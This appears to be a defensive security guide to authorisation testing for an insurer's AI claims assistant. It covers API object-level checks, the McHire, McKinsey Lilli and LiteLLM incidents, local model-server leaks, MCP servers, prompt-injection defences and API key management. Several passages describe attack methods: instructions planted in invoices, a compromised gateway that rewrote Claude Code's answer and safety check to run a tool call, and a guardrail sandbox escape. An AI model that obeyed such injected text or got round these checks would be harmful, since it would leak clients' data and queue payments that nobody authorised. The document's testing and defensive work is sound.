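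A response code is useful but incomplete evidence. According to Y-Security's *02 API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), a secure API generally answers an unauthorised request with code 401 or 403, while code 200 (success) points to a flaw if the object belongs to someone else. But some servers answer 404 ("not found") to avoid confirming that the object exists, and some send code 200 with an error message inside. Testers should therefore put a unique marker in each object and look for it in the response. After trying to change or delete an object, they should log in as its owner and check whether it is intact.

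Y-Security also recommends checking requests that return lists. A request for "all conversations" doesn't contain an identifier, so a tester who only swaps identifiers won't notice if it returns both companies' conversations.

An outside tester can only guess which requests the insurer means to allow. AppSec Labs' *Authorization testing* describes how the testing firm asks the client for a description of which roles should reach which functions, and for an account for every role. If the client can't supply an account, the firm reports that role's part of the matrix as untested, much as the AI Exchange advises.

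Preparing all this takes effort, which is why penetration testers tend to overlook access-control flaws, according to NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025). Once the expected answers exist, though, a script can send 120 requests in a few minutes. Most of them never reach the model, so they use no tokens. The main exception is creating a fine-tuned model, which can be tested with a tiny training file. OWASP advises repeating the tests at each release, because most authorisation problems arise when developers add or change a feature without working out how it affects the existing rules.

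### Why one test account is not enough

A tester who has only the car-hire handler's account can't tell whether the insurer's file endpoint checks who owns each file. With or without that check, the endpoint would return a file the tester had uploaded and report that no file exists for a made-up identifier. Only a request for a real file that belongs to someone else would show whether the endpoint checks ownership, and the tester doesn't have the identifier of one.

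With an account in each company, the testers can upload a file as the haulage firm's handler, note its identifier, and request it as the car-hire firm's handler. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends having at least two users who own different objects, partly so that the tester doesn't have to guess object names.

Long random identifiers are impractical to guess. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends them alongside proper checks. They make a flaw harder to exploit but don't remove it, since identifiers also appear in shared links, server logs and emails to the support desk. A tester guessing from one account would see only "not found" responses and might easily conclude that the endpoint was secure.

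The insurer's four accounts include only one ordinary user at each company, so the testers can't find out whether two handlers at the car-hire firm can read each other's conversations. If the insurer means to keep those private, it needs a fifth account. The testers should also repeat the matrix with the haulage firm's objects, in case the insurer configured the two tenants differently.

One account can be enough for the test when identifiers are consecutive numbers, because the tester can try the number before their own. But the tester then opens a real person's record, as happened with a recruitment chatbot in 2025.

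### McHire and Lilli

Most McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a Paradox.ai platform whose chatbot, Olivia, collects personal details and shift preferences. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they tested the platform. They applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset responses. They then found a staff login page that accepted a default password and gave them administrator access to a test restaurant.

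They then looked at how the site fetched an applicant's record. The request included a number, and when they lowered it they received another applicant's contact details. The API had checked that they were logged in but not that the applicant had applied to their restaurant, which is an object-level authorisation failure. The record also included a token that would have let them log in as the applicant and read the raw chat.

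The researchers put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million. Their own test application was numbered slightly above 64 million, so the figure probably counts the records they could have accessed. They don't report downloading them. Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of their report on 30 June 2025 and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both problems. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company acknowledged the findings and said they didn't affect its other clients.

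The McHire flaw was not specific to AI. A recruitment site with an ordinary form and the same missing check would have leaked data in the same way, and the only AI-specific attack the researchers tried failed. The chatbot matters only because it affects the kind of data at risk, since people may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't be asked on a form.

The other case concerns Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security company CodeWall, the company's autonomous agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints in February 2026. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login. One of these saved users' searches and put part of the caller's request directly into a database command, so an outsider without credentials could run their own commands on the database. The agent combined this flaw, a decades-old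 type known as SQL injection, with an object-level flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall, which sells automated penetration testing, reports that within two hours its agent could read and write the whole production database, which by its count held 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that there was a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. Both accounts may be accurate, because the agent may have been able to read client data without doing so.

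Lilli did have one AI-specific weakness. The same database held the system prompts, and CodeWall counted 95 model configurations in all. An attacker with write access could have changed how Lilli answered tens of thousands of consultants without touching its code. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, likewise calls the way in a set of classic application failures and the writable prompts a newer kind of risk. CodeWall doesn't report changing a prompt. It argues that such a change would leave no log trail, but a database that records edits would show who made them.

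The insurer's access matrix would have revealed the endpoints that required no login, but not that the code for saving searches could also rewrite system prompts. That permission belongs to the application's database account rather than to any caller, so testers need to ask for the account's permissions separately.

### The LiteLLM chain

A gateway concentrates these risks because it holds the keys to every model behind it. On 11 June 2026, Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* disclosed three flaws in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Together they let an ordinary user become the gateway's administrator and then run code on its server.

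LiteLLM has three relevant roles. An ordinary user can call models and create keys for personal use, an organisation administrator manages one organisation, and a proxy administrator controls the whole gateway. The software was supposed to check permissions twice. A route gate would check whether the caller could reach an endpoint's address (a "route" in LiteLLM), and the endpoint's own code would then check what the caller could do there.

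**Route permissions on new keys (CVE-2026-47101).** When users create a LiteLLM key, they can attach a list of the routes it may use. The list is meant to restrict the key, for example so that a reporting script can read only spending totals. But if a user's role didn't permit a route, LiteLLM also checked the list and allowed the request if the route was on it. *CVE-2026-47101* (2026), in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that LiteLLM stored the list without comparing it with the user's own permissions. Ordinary users could therefore create keys that gave them access to administrators' routes.

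GitLab's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026) classes the flaw as incorrect authorisation. In OWASP's terms, it began as a property-level flaw, because users could write values into a field that they had no right to set. It became a function-level flaw when this let them call administrators' operations.

**The self-editable role (CVE-2026-47102).** LiteLLM let users update their own records. The code checked that the record belonged to the caller but didn't stop the caller changing any field in it, including their role. This is a property-level authorisation failure. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-47102* warns that an organisation administrator could exploit it directly and gain control of all users, teams, keys, models and prompt history. The route gate blocked ordinary users from the update endpoint, so they first needed a key with wider route access.

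**The sandbox escape (CVE-2026-40217).** Administrators can upload Python code to LiteLLM as a guardrail, a filter that runs on the traffic. The gateway ran this code in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the rest of the server, but the sandbox left dangerous functions accessible. Ordinary users could exploit this isolation failure because the endpoints that accepted the code also had a function-level authorisation flaw. They relied on the route gate and didn't check for an administrator themselves. Another security firm, X41 D-Sec, independently found a way past the text filter on a related test endpoint.

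Obsidian reported all three flaws to BerriAI, the company that maintains LiteLLM, on 19 February. Five days later BerriAI merged a patch that made the guardrail endpoints check for an administrator. This closed the shortest path, from a widened key straight to running code, but it left the other two flaws open, and X41's way past the filter still worked. An ordinary user could still create a widened key, use it to edit the role field, and pass the new check as a genuine administrator.

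BerriAI fixed the role field and replaced the sandbox's filter in version 1.83.10, on 22 April. The last fixes for new keys came in version 1.83.14, because BerriAI had to find all the operations that wrote the same unchecked list. Obsidian dates that version to 25 April, but The Hacker News gives 2 May, the date on GitHub. On Obsidian's dates, companies that installed the first patch promptly remained vulnerable to the longer attack for about two months.

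The version number matters more than the date. In its advisory on the role field, Red Hat correctly tells users to install 1.83.10 or later to fix that flaw. But a company that stopped at 1.83.10 would still have had the flaw in new keys, which INCIBE and GitLab both list as affecting every version before 1.83.14. The two authorisation flaws had no CVE numbers until late May, nearly four weeks after the final fix. Until then, a scan that relied on CVE entries couldn't have reported either flaw, and only a test of the gateway's behaviour would have found them.

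| Flaw | Kind | Fixed in | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route permissions on new keys | Property level, with a function-level effect | 1.83.14 | As an ordinary user, request a key with more access than the role has, and confirm that the gateway refuses to create it or to honour it |
| Self-editable role | Property level | 1.83.10 | In each role, try to change every protected field in one's own record, then read the record back |
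| Sandbox escape | Failed isolation behind a missing function-level check | 1.83.10 | Call the endpoint's code as a non-administrator with the route gate bypassed; separately, in an isolated copy, check that uploaded code can't read a marker file outside the sandbox |

A standard access matrix could have missed the first two flaws. If the testers had used only the keys that the company issued to them, the route gate would have refused every administrative request and the gateway would have passed. They had to test the keys that an ordinary user could make. The gate would also have refused an ordinary user who tried to edit the role field with an ordinary key. An organisation administrator's account would have revealed that flaw at once, which supports AppSec Labs' insistence on an account for every role.

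Obsidian blames the whole chain on one repeated assumption, that an earlier layer had already checked the request. It recommends that each endpoint check the caller's right to perform the action, even if the route gate has let the request in. Both the advice and the flaws are old, but what an attacker could do after exploiting the flaws was more specific to AI.

With control of the server, the attacker could collect the company's keys for every model provider and read all the prompts and answers passing through. The attacker could also rewrite the answers, as Obsidian demonstrated with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The compromised gateway replaced the model's answer with a tool call chosen by the researchers and altered the safety check that should have stopped it, and the agent then ran the call on the developer's machine. In prompt injection, an attacker has to get the model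 to produce the harmful call, but here the researchers wrote it themselves. If the insurer's gateway were compromised in the same way, its assistant could queue a payment that no model had recommended, and the handler who approves payments would be the last safeguard.

Obsidian scores the chain at 9.9 out of 10 for severity, while the advisories give the two authorisation flaws 8.8 each. The Hacker News notes that Obsidian reported a working demonstration, not attacks in the wild, although attackers did exploit a separate database flaw in LiteLLM and tamper with two of its packages that spring. Even after an upgrade, LiteLLM lets proxy administrators register tools that the gateway launches as programs on its own server, so Obsidian advises companies to treat the role as equivalent to access to the machine.

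### Saved conversations on a local model server

The insurer rents its model, but a company that runs one on its own hardware also has to keep users apart on the inference server. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested how well popular software for running models locally protects prompts. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three programs: llama.cpp, which runs the model, and LM Studio and Ollama, which people install on their own computers to manage and chat with models.

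The researchers divided the problem into four boundaries: loading the model file, clearing the prompt from memory, keeping the prompt out of stored files, and separating clients who share a server. For most tests they planted a new random marker in each prompt, after checking that it wasn't already in the place they meant to search. Finding the marker there later showed which request had leaked. This method applies the idea of the invented phone number in the haulage file to every layer of the software.

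At the first boundary, the researchers ran the model-loading code more than 12 million times in 24 hours with altered files, and it neither crashed nor accepted a malformed one. But each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in memory. After twelve simulated tenants had used one server in turn, the researchers could recover text from eleven of them. A patch that wiped some of the memory cut the volume of recovered text by 69%, but they could still recover text from eleven tenants. To exploit this, an attacker would need a program running on the same machine under the same user account, so a test of the API alone wouldn't find it.

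The tested version of LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log by default, and stopped when the researchers turned that setting off. They found no prompts in the files that Ollama kept.

The authorisation flaw was at the fourth boundary. The server in llama.cpp has an optional feature that saves the state of a conversation so that a client can resume it later. The researchers set up two clients with different valid keys, saved a conversation as the first and tried to restore it as the second. The restore succeeded in all 200 trials, which puts the true success rate at 98.1% or more with 95% confidence. The server checked that the key was valid but not that the conversation belonged to the client, which is the same object-level failure as in McHire.

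Next they asked each model to continue the restored conversation and checked its answer for the first client's secret. The secret appeared in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen each repeated it in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 and Phi-4 in one. A short test that relied on Phi-4's answers would probably have missed the flaw, whereas a direct request to restore the other client's conversation revealed it on the first attempt.

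An ownership check would fix saved conversations, but it would not stop a second leak that Ibrahim and colleagues found between clients. The server reuses earlier work when a new prompt opens with the same text as a previous one, so it responds faster. With Nemotron, the first token arrived after an average of 20 milliseconds if the server had already processed the opening text and 786 milliseconds if it hadn't. In the researchers' samples, the two groups of times never overlapped for any of the four models, even over a real internet connection. Someone who can guess how another client's prompt begins could use the delay to check the guess. This is a side channel, which leaks information through a by-product such as timing, so an ownership check can't stop it because the attacker never requests another client's object.

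These results come from the researchers' own servers, running one version of llama.cpp with the saving feature switched on. They are weak evidence about commercial providers, whose software may differ. The missing check was not specific to AI, but saved model states are unusual objects, and testers could easily leave them out of a matrix built around files and messages. A company that runs such a server should add them as a seventh object type, which increases the insurer's matrix from 120 cells to 140.

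## Authorisation when the model retrieves or acts for a user

When a handler asks the claims assistant a question, the assistant selects which records to fetch, whereas in an ordinary API the handler's software requests a particular record. The assistant usually fetches records through a service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. Because the assistant serves both client companies, its service account can read both companies' files.

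Suppose the car-hire firm's handler asks about claim 4471, which belongs to the haulage firm. The claim could leak in five steps:

1. The gateway confirms that the handler's key is valid and allows chat.
2. The model outputs a tool call for claim 4471.
3. The application runs the call with the service account's credentials.
4. The claims database confirms that the service account may read every claim, and returns the record.
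5. The model summarises the record for the handler.

The gateway and the database worked as designed, but neither compared the handler's company with the claim's owner. The assistant acted as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own wider permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. A mistyped claim number would be enough to cause this leak.

Prompt injection lets people exploit the same gap on purpose. The handler might type text that gets the model to request haulage claims despite the system prompt. A garage with no account might also put such text in an invoice. When the handler opens the invoice, the model might look up other claims and copy details from them into a reply to the garage. The garage would then benefit from permissions that neither it nor the handler has.

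Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the caller's rights. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known fix stops injected text from misleading it. The software around the model can still check the caller's rights, so testers should look for access control there.

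### Why a refusal is not an access control

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove that a model's judgement can't guarantee authorisation. They imagine two cases in which the model receives exactly the same text, but the document's author has the right to take the requested action in only one of them. A fixed rule that uses only the text must give the same decision in both cases, so it either allows an unauthorised action or blocks an authorised one. For the insurer, the document might be a note saying that the March payment is approved, and the model can't tell from the words alone whether the claims manager or a garage wrote it.

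Developers can add the author's name to the prompt so that the two texts differ, but the model may ignore the name, and an attacker may be able to forge it. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to try forging a document's source, author and date, and to check whether the system then trusts the document more.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first on the list. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, is third. Like the AI Exchange, the list warns against relying on hidden instructions alone for authorisation.

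Testers should still measure how often injection works, because a lower rate makes an attack slower and easier to notice. They can put a harmless instruction in a document and submit the document as an outsider would, for example by emailing an invoice. The AI Exchange recommends confirming that the search returns the document before testing whether the model follows the instruction. Otherwise, a clean result might only mean that the instruction did not reach the model.

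### Testing what the search returns

Document search normally works on a copy of the documents. Software splits each file into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. The source system's permissions don't protect this copy unless the software attaches them to every passage and applies them to every search.

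When testers query the index directly, they should compare the results for each user with that user's permissions in the source system, as the AI Exchange recommends. Any document that the searches return but the user can't open in the source system is a leak. If the searches miss a document that the user can open, the filter may be too strict or the test searches may have been poor.

The insurer's testers could upload 20 documents for each company, each containing a unique marked sentence, and search for all 40 sentences from each of the four accounts. These 160 searches don't need the language model. Each account should find its own company's 20 documents and none of the other's. The testers would search for the exact sentence because a vague question might miss a forbidden document only because others ranked higher. The successful searches are also a positive control. If the haulage firm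 can't find its own document, the car-hire firm's failure to find it doesn't show that the access controls work.

The number of results can also reveal information about other tenants. Some systems pick the ten best matches from all tenants and then remove those the user isn't allowed to read. A car-hire handler who gets only three results could guess that the haulage firm has seven closely matching documents. SC Media reports a similar warning in the new Top 10, that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when authentication works. Applying the tenant filter before ranking removes this clue.

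Permissions also change after the software has copied a document. The AI Exchange tells testers to check that deletions, corrections and new restrictions reach both the index and any cache:

| Change in the source system | What the testers check afterwards |
|---|---|
| The owner deletes a file | No search returns a passage from it, and a repeated question doesn't produce a stored answer based on it |
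| The owner corrects a file | Searches return only the corrected text |
| An administrator restricts a file | People who lost access can't find it, but those who kept access can |
| A handler loses access to the service | The handler's existing session can no longer search |

The testers should search before the change, immediately after it, and then at intervals until the old text disappears. If the insurer updates its index once an hour, a deleted medical report could remain searchable for almost an hour. The insurer may accept that delay, but the testers should report its length.

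Someone who obtains the stored embeddings may be able to recover the original text without using the search. To test this, the AI Exchange recommends giving testers read access to the embeddings, as if a backup had leaked, and asking them to try to reconstruct the text.

The live assistant could still leak even if all these direct searches pass. The index might filter correctly for the handler's credentials, but the assistant might search with its service account. Testers can catch this with the logs OWASP recommends, which record the identity and filters behind each search and identify the passages added to the prompt. OWASP advises logging identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of the text) instead of the passages, because a log full of retrieved text could also leak.

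### When the model declines to use a forbidden passage

Suppose a search by the car-hire handler gives the model a passage from a haulage driver's medical report, and the model refuses to discuss another company's claims with the handler. The search has still failed under the AI Exchange's rule, because the passage has already left the trust boundary.

The insurer's engineers could reasonably object that nobody read anything they shouldn't have. The insurer already holds both companies' files, and its contract with the model provider may allow it to send either company's data. The passage moved between two parts of a system that is allowed to process it, and the handler received only a refusal. By that reasoning, the AI Exchange wrongly treats an internal processing step as a disclosure. Some useful features also depend on wide access. For example, a fraud check might compare invoices from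 both companies and tell a handler only that an invoice number has appeared before.

The objection is right about the harm so far, and this refusal was not a data breach. But the objection is much weaker as a defence of the control. If the search mistakenly retrieved such a passage 200 times a day, and the model disclosed it in one answer out of 200, the insurer would average one leak a day. The passage might also remain in the conversation history, where a later question could lead the model to disclose it. Even the refusal could reveal that the haulage firm has a claim on the subject.

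A design that searches widely and then removes forbidden passages in code, before the model reads them, would fail the AI Exchange's test of the search index. But it does have an access control, which testers can check by inspecting the finished prompt. The fraud check could work similarly, with ordinary code comparing the invoice numbers and giving the model only a yes or no.

The testers should therefore report retrieval and disclosure separately. Suppose one search returned the forbidden passage, but 200 attempts to extract it through the chat endpoint all failed. The testers would report a confirmed authorisation flaw, no observed disclosure, and an upper limit of about 1.5% on the disclosure rate. The insurer should fix the flaw in the search itself, and can use that limit to decide how urgently to do so.

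### Testing tool calls

A tool call can change records as well as read them. The testers begin with a valid call to the payment function, sent directly to the code that checks permissions. They then change one thing at a time, so each refusal shows which check worked.

| Change to a valid payment call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Use a claim number from the other company | Refusal |
| Name a payee who has no connection with the claim | Refusal |
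| Raise the amount above the approved value | Refusal |
| Send the call with no user identity, only the service account's | Refusal |
| Put another user's name in the call's parameters | Refusal, or the code ignores the name and uses the signed-in user |
| Send the same call twice | One queued payment |

The application has to take the user's identity from the signed-in session, never from the model's output. If the model fills in a "requested by" field, an attacker might be able to change it to an administrator's name by planting instructions in an invoice the model reads.

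The identity also needs to reach the system that holds the data. The testers can sign in as each company's handler, ask the assistant to look up one of that company's claims, and read the database's log. The log should show two different users. If it shows the same service account twice, the database can't apply either handler's permissions, and the insurer depends entirely on checks in the application. Those checks may be sound, but the testers then have to examine every route from the application to the database. OWASP recommends logging the identity behind each tool call, the tenant it affects, whether a person approved it, and whether the access rules allowed it.

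Two calls that are each permitted can together leak data. For example, the car-hire handler may read a medical report and may also write to a garage, but the garage has no right to the report. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule under which a tool may send data out only if every recipient may read it. The software has to label the data when it reads it and keep the label through every later step. Testers can check the rule by having the assistant read a marked report and then draft a message to a test garage.

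The refused calls can also test the insurer's monitoring. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning. After sending a series of forbidden calls, the testers should ask whether anyone at the insurer received an alert.

### Privileges on Model Context Protocol servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect models to tools. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools, and an AI application reads the list and calls the tools it needs. If the insurer put its claims database behind an MCP server, that server could become the confused deputy. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the systems behind an MCP server authorise requests by the server's identity alone and can't tell which agent made them.

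The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its authorisation rules on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for its own use and forbids it from passing them on to other services. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that a server that needs another service must get a separate credential for it. These rules stop a dishonest server from reusing a customer's token elsewhere.

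These rules alone don't prevent the confused deputy problem. If the insurer's MCP server uses a separate credential that can read every claim, the database still receives the same credential whichever handler makes the request. The server has to check the handler's rights or get a credential limited to that handler. (The specification uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks that obtain a token without the user's consent.) Dissanayaka adds that a user consents once, while an agent may act hundreds of calls later. A valid token therefore doesn't show that the user wanted a particular action.

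*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, 40.55% of which required no authentication. Most of the open servers sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database.

The same researchers examined the OAuth process on 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one. On 18 of them (15.1%), a flaw involved the link between the server's own authorisation and that of another service. The researchers chose servers that let new applications register automatically, and they had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. The findings are therefore strong evidence that these flaws are common on open servers, but much weaker evidence about servers inside companies.

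In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Some of these may still have restricted access with an API key, as 29% of servers in the larger study did. More worryingly, Padilla counted 687 tool instances that offered to run system commands without any access control.

Huang and colleagues studied the confused deputy more directly. They analysed the source code of 6,137 MCP servers to see whether each one checked the caller's authorisation on every call. They classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure because the servers either made no check or reused an earlier approval without confirming who was calling. The paper's breakdown by category covers only about 5,400 servers, of which the insecure ones make up about 53%. Reusing an approval does little harm if only one person can reach the server, but source code alone doesn't show whether that is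 the case. Reuse could be serious on a server that the insurer's two clients share. A tester can sign in as the car-hire handler, then send a call from the haulage firm's account without signing in again, and see whether the server accepts it.

Many servers also offer more tools than an application needs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server exposed more than 90 tools, including some that deleted files or logs, and that most AI applications gave users no easy way to switch off the dangerous ones. Usage is also shifting towards tools that change something outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which the share of usage from such tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The insurer's assistant needs to look up claims and queue payments,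 so its testers should list every other tool it can reach and ask why it has access.

The list may soon be out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined servers in a public MCP registry and found that half of those with several versions had changed their advertised description, software packages or address between versions. It also found 370 servers, possibly including some from that half, that had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Testers should save the tool list and server address with their results, and the insurer should repeat the permission tests when either changes.

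### Limiting what an injected model can do

David C argues that developers should plan for prompt injection to succeed, because training and filters may never eliminate it. At worst, a successful injection is the same as giving the attacker direct access to every tool available to the model. Developers should use controls outside the model to limit the possible damage, and avoid using a model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

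The case for limiting permissions rests on the claim that nobody can yet show that a particular assistant will never obey injected text, which the test results so far support. It doesn't depend on the stronger claim that nobody can eliminate injection. That is a judgement about current models, and David C says only that there is a good chance it's true.

David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt turn a similar idea into a formal condition. If I is the set of people whose text influenced an action a, then:

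allow a only if I is known and not empty, and every person in I has permission to do a

They prove that this rule prevents anyone from gaining extra privileges through the model, provided the system keeps a complete record of who influenced each action and checks current permissions every time. The rule doesn't stop people from misusing permissions they already have.

Under this rule, the insurer's assistant couldn't queue a payment once it had read a garage's invoice, because the handler may queue payments but a garage may not. Most claims include an invoice, so the assistant couldn't queue payment for most claims, even when the invoice is honest. The insurer could have the assistant draft the payment for the handler to enter, or it could give garages a narrow right to trigger payment of a quote that a handler has already approved. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't claim that their design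 preserves usefulness. Their benchmark runs only read data, so the results don't show how well the design controls real actions.

A less restrictive design, CaMeL, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program specifying which tools to call. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't call tools. An invoice could change a value the program uses, such as the amount, but it couldn't add a payment. The insurer would still need a rule that checks the amount.

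*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in systems where a coordinating agent gives tasks to several others, using 949 attack cases on each of five models. Without the design, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, and protecting each agent separately cut this to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the success rate to zero.

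Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had failed 36.1% and 24.6% of the time without protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without the design. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks, since stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

The design also made the agents less useful, though the effect was smaller for the strongest models. Most of the failures arose because the first model has to write its plan before the data is read. If a garage's letter shows that the insurer needs a second quote, an ordinary assistant can request one, but this assistant can't unless the plan already allowed for it.

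*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, tested a simplified control based on CaMeL and an adapted version of Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use. Neither clearly reduced the attack success rate, and the adapted Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models on which this was measured. These conclusions apply only to the adapted versions, which controlled command-line commands. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from a different benchmark, in which Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%.

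The type of tool may explain part of the difference. A command line can read, change or send almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that blocks only harmful commands. The insurer's payment function accepts only a few values, such as a claim number, a payee and an amount, and code can check each of them. Narrow tools are therefore a better choice for the insurer than general ones, whichever design it adopts.

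Testers can measure the worst case without a successful injection by replacing the model with a script that sends any tool call they choose, using the car-hire handler's session. An injected model could do anything the script can do, so the script should never be able to exceed the handler's rights in the access matrix. If the insurer has adopted the rule about outside text, the script should be able to do even less after the session has opened an invoice. The testers should then reconnect the model, run a set of ordinary claims with all the restrictions on, and report how many it completes. If the restrictions block too many legitimate claims, the insurer's staff will probably look for ways around them.

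## Key management from issue to revocation

The access tests so far assume that the person using a key is the person who received it. Neither the insurer's gateway nor its model provider can confirm that, because a plain API key usually works from any computer, with no second step such as a code sent to a phone.

A stolen AI key also costs money quickly. A thief with the insurer's provider key can start running models immediately, and the insurer gets the bill, whereas a thief with the password to its payroll system still has to find a way to move money out. The same key may also give access to stored data. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* lists uploaded files and cached content among the data that a key for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, can access. Keys for cloud computing accounts have all these properties too, and some can do far more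 damage, so AI keys differ from them only in degree.

The insurer has two kinds of key to manage. It pays for the model with its provider key, and it issues its own gateway keys to the car-hire and haulage firms. Both kinds go through the same stages:

| Stage | Tester's question | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Does every working key have an owner and a purpose? | Every key in the provider's console and the gateway's database matches an inventory entry with a named owner, one application and an expiry date |
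| Scope | What could a thief do with this key today? | The calls that the application needs succeed, and all others fail |
| Storage | Where can someone read the full key? | A search finds it only in the secret store and in the program that uses it |
| Use | Would anyone notice a thief using it? | A test call from an unfamiliar address raises an alert within the agreed time |
| Rotation | Can the insurer replace the key without an outage? | Ordinary claims work on the new key, and no traffic remains on the old one |
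| Revocation | How long does a deleted key keep working? | Every request fails after the agreed time, from every region tested |

### Issue and scope

Testers should take their list of keys from the provider's console and the gateway's database rather than from staff, who may have forgotten old keys. They should also try to create keys from an ordinary account, because LiteLLM users could once give their own keys access to administrators' routes.

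The claims assistant's provider key needs permission to run one model, but not to create other keys, start training jobs or read files that another project uploaded. Google's documentation explains how to restrict a key to particular APIs and internet addresses. An address restriction is especially useful because it stops a stolen key from working in most other places, and testers can check it with one call from outside the permitted range.

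A key's scope can also change after its owner issues it. Leon describes how Google told developers for over a decade that keys for services such as Maps were not secret. These keys identified a project for billing, and Google's instructions had developers paste them into public web pages. Google later launched a Gemini API that accepted the same keys. If someone enabled Gemini on a project, the project's unrestricted keys gained access to it, even if they had been on a public page for years. According to Leon, the owners got no warning.

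Leon's team at Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 live Google keys that also gave access to Gemini. One had been public on a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first classed the behaviour as intended, then reclassified it as a bug a week later, after the researchers sent examples of Google's own keys.

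The Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, as Google (2026) announced on its developer forum. Google also planned to refuse all keys of the old type from September. The replacement auth keys work only with Gemini by default.

A scope test on the day of issue would not have caught this problem, because the Maps key had the right permissions then. Nobody edited the key afterwards, but somebody changed the project it belonged to. The insurer should repeat the scope test whenever anyone enables a new service on the same account, and include the keys listed in its inventory as safe to publish.

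### Where keys leak

Testers look for keys in source code, build logs, chat tools and support tickets. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 28% of the incidents occurred only outside code repositories. GitGuardian, which sells software that scans repositories for secrets, also found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers may be less careful with code they expect to stay private.

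A key that is not in the source code can still appear on the finished website. Developers often keep a key in an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on, so the source code contains only the name. Before publication, a build tool combines many scripts into one file, called a bundle. If the tool is badly configured, it replaces the name with the key itself, and every visitor's browser downloads the key with the bundle.

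In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on about 10 million websites, as a browser would load them, using a public crawl from September 2025. JavaScript files accounted for 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles from common build tools. A scan of the insurer's source code alone could therefore miss exposed keys. The testers also need to search everything the live site sends to a browser, including scripts from other companies, which contained 24% of the exposed OpenAI keys in the study.

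Some developers knew about the exposure. One told the researchers that the company had scrambled its keys so that scanning tools would miss them. A browser has to unscramble such a key to use it, so a thief can do the same.

Keys also commonly leak through logs. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public AI applications on three model hubs, which are websites where developers share models and run small applications built on them. They flagged 936 applications whose developers had stored their secrets as the hub recommended, but whose code appeared to write those secrets to a log. On Hugging Face, the largest of the three hubs, any user could read a public application's logs. The researchers checked 500 of the flagged applications by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. If the rest leaked at the same rate, there were about 176 leaks in all.

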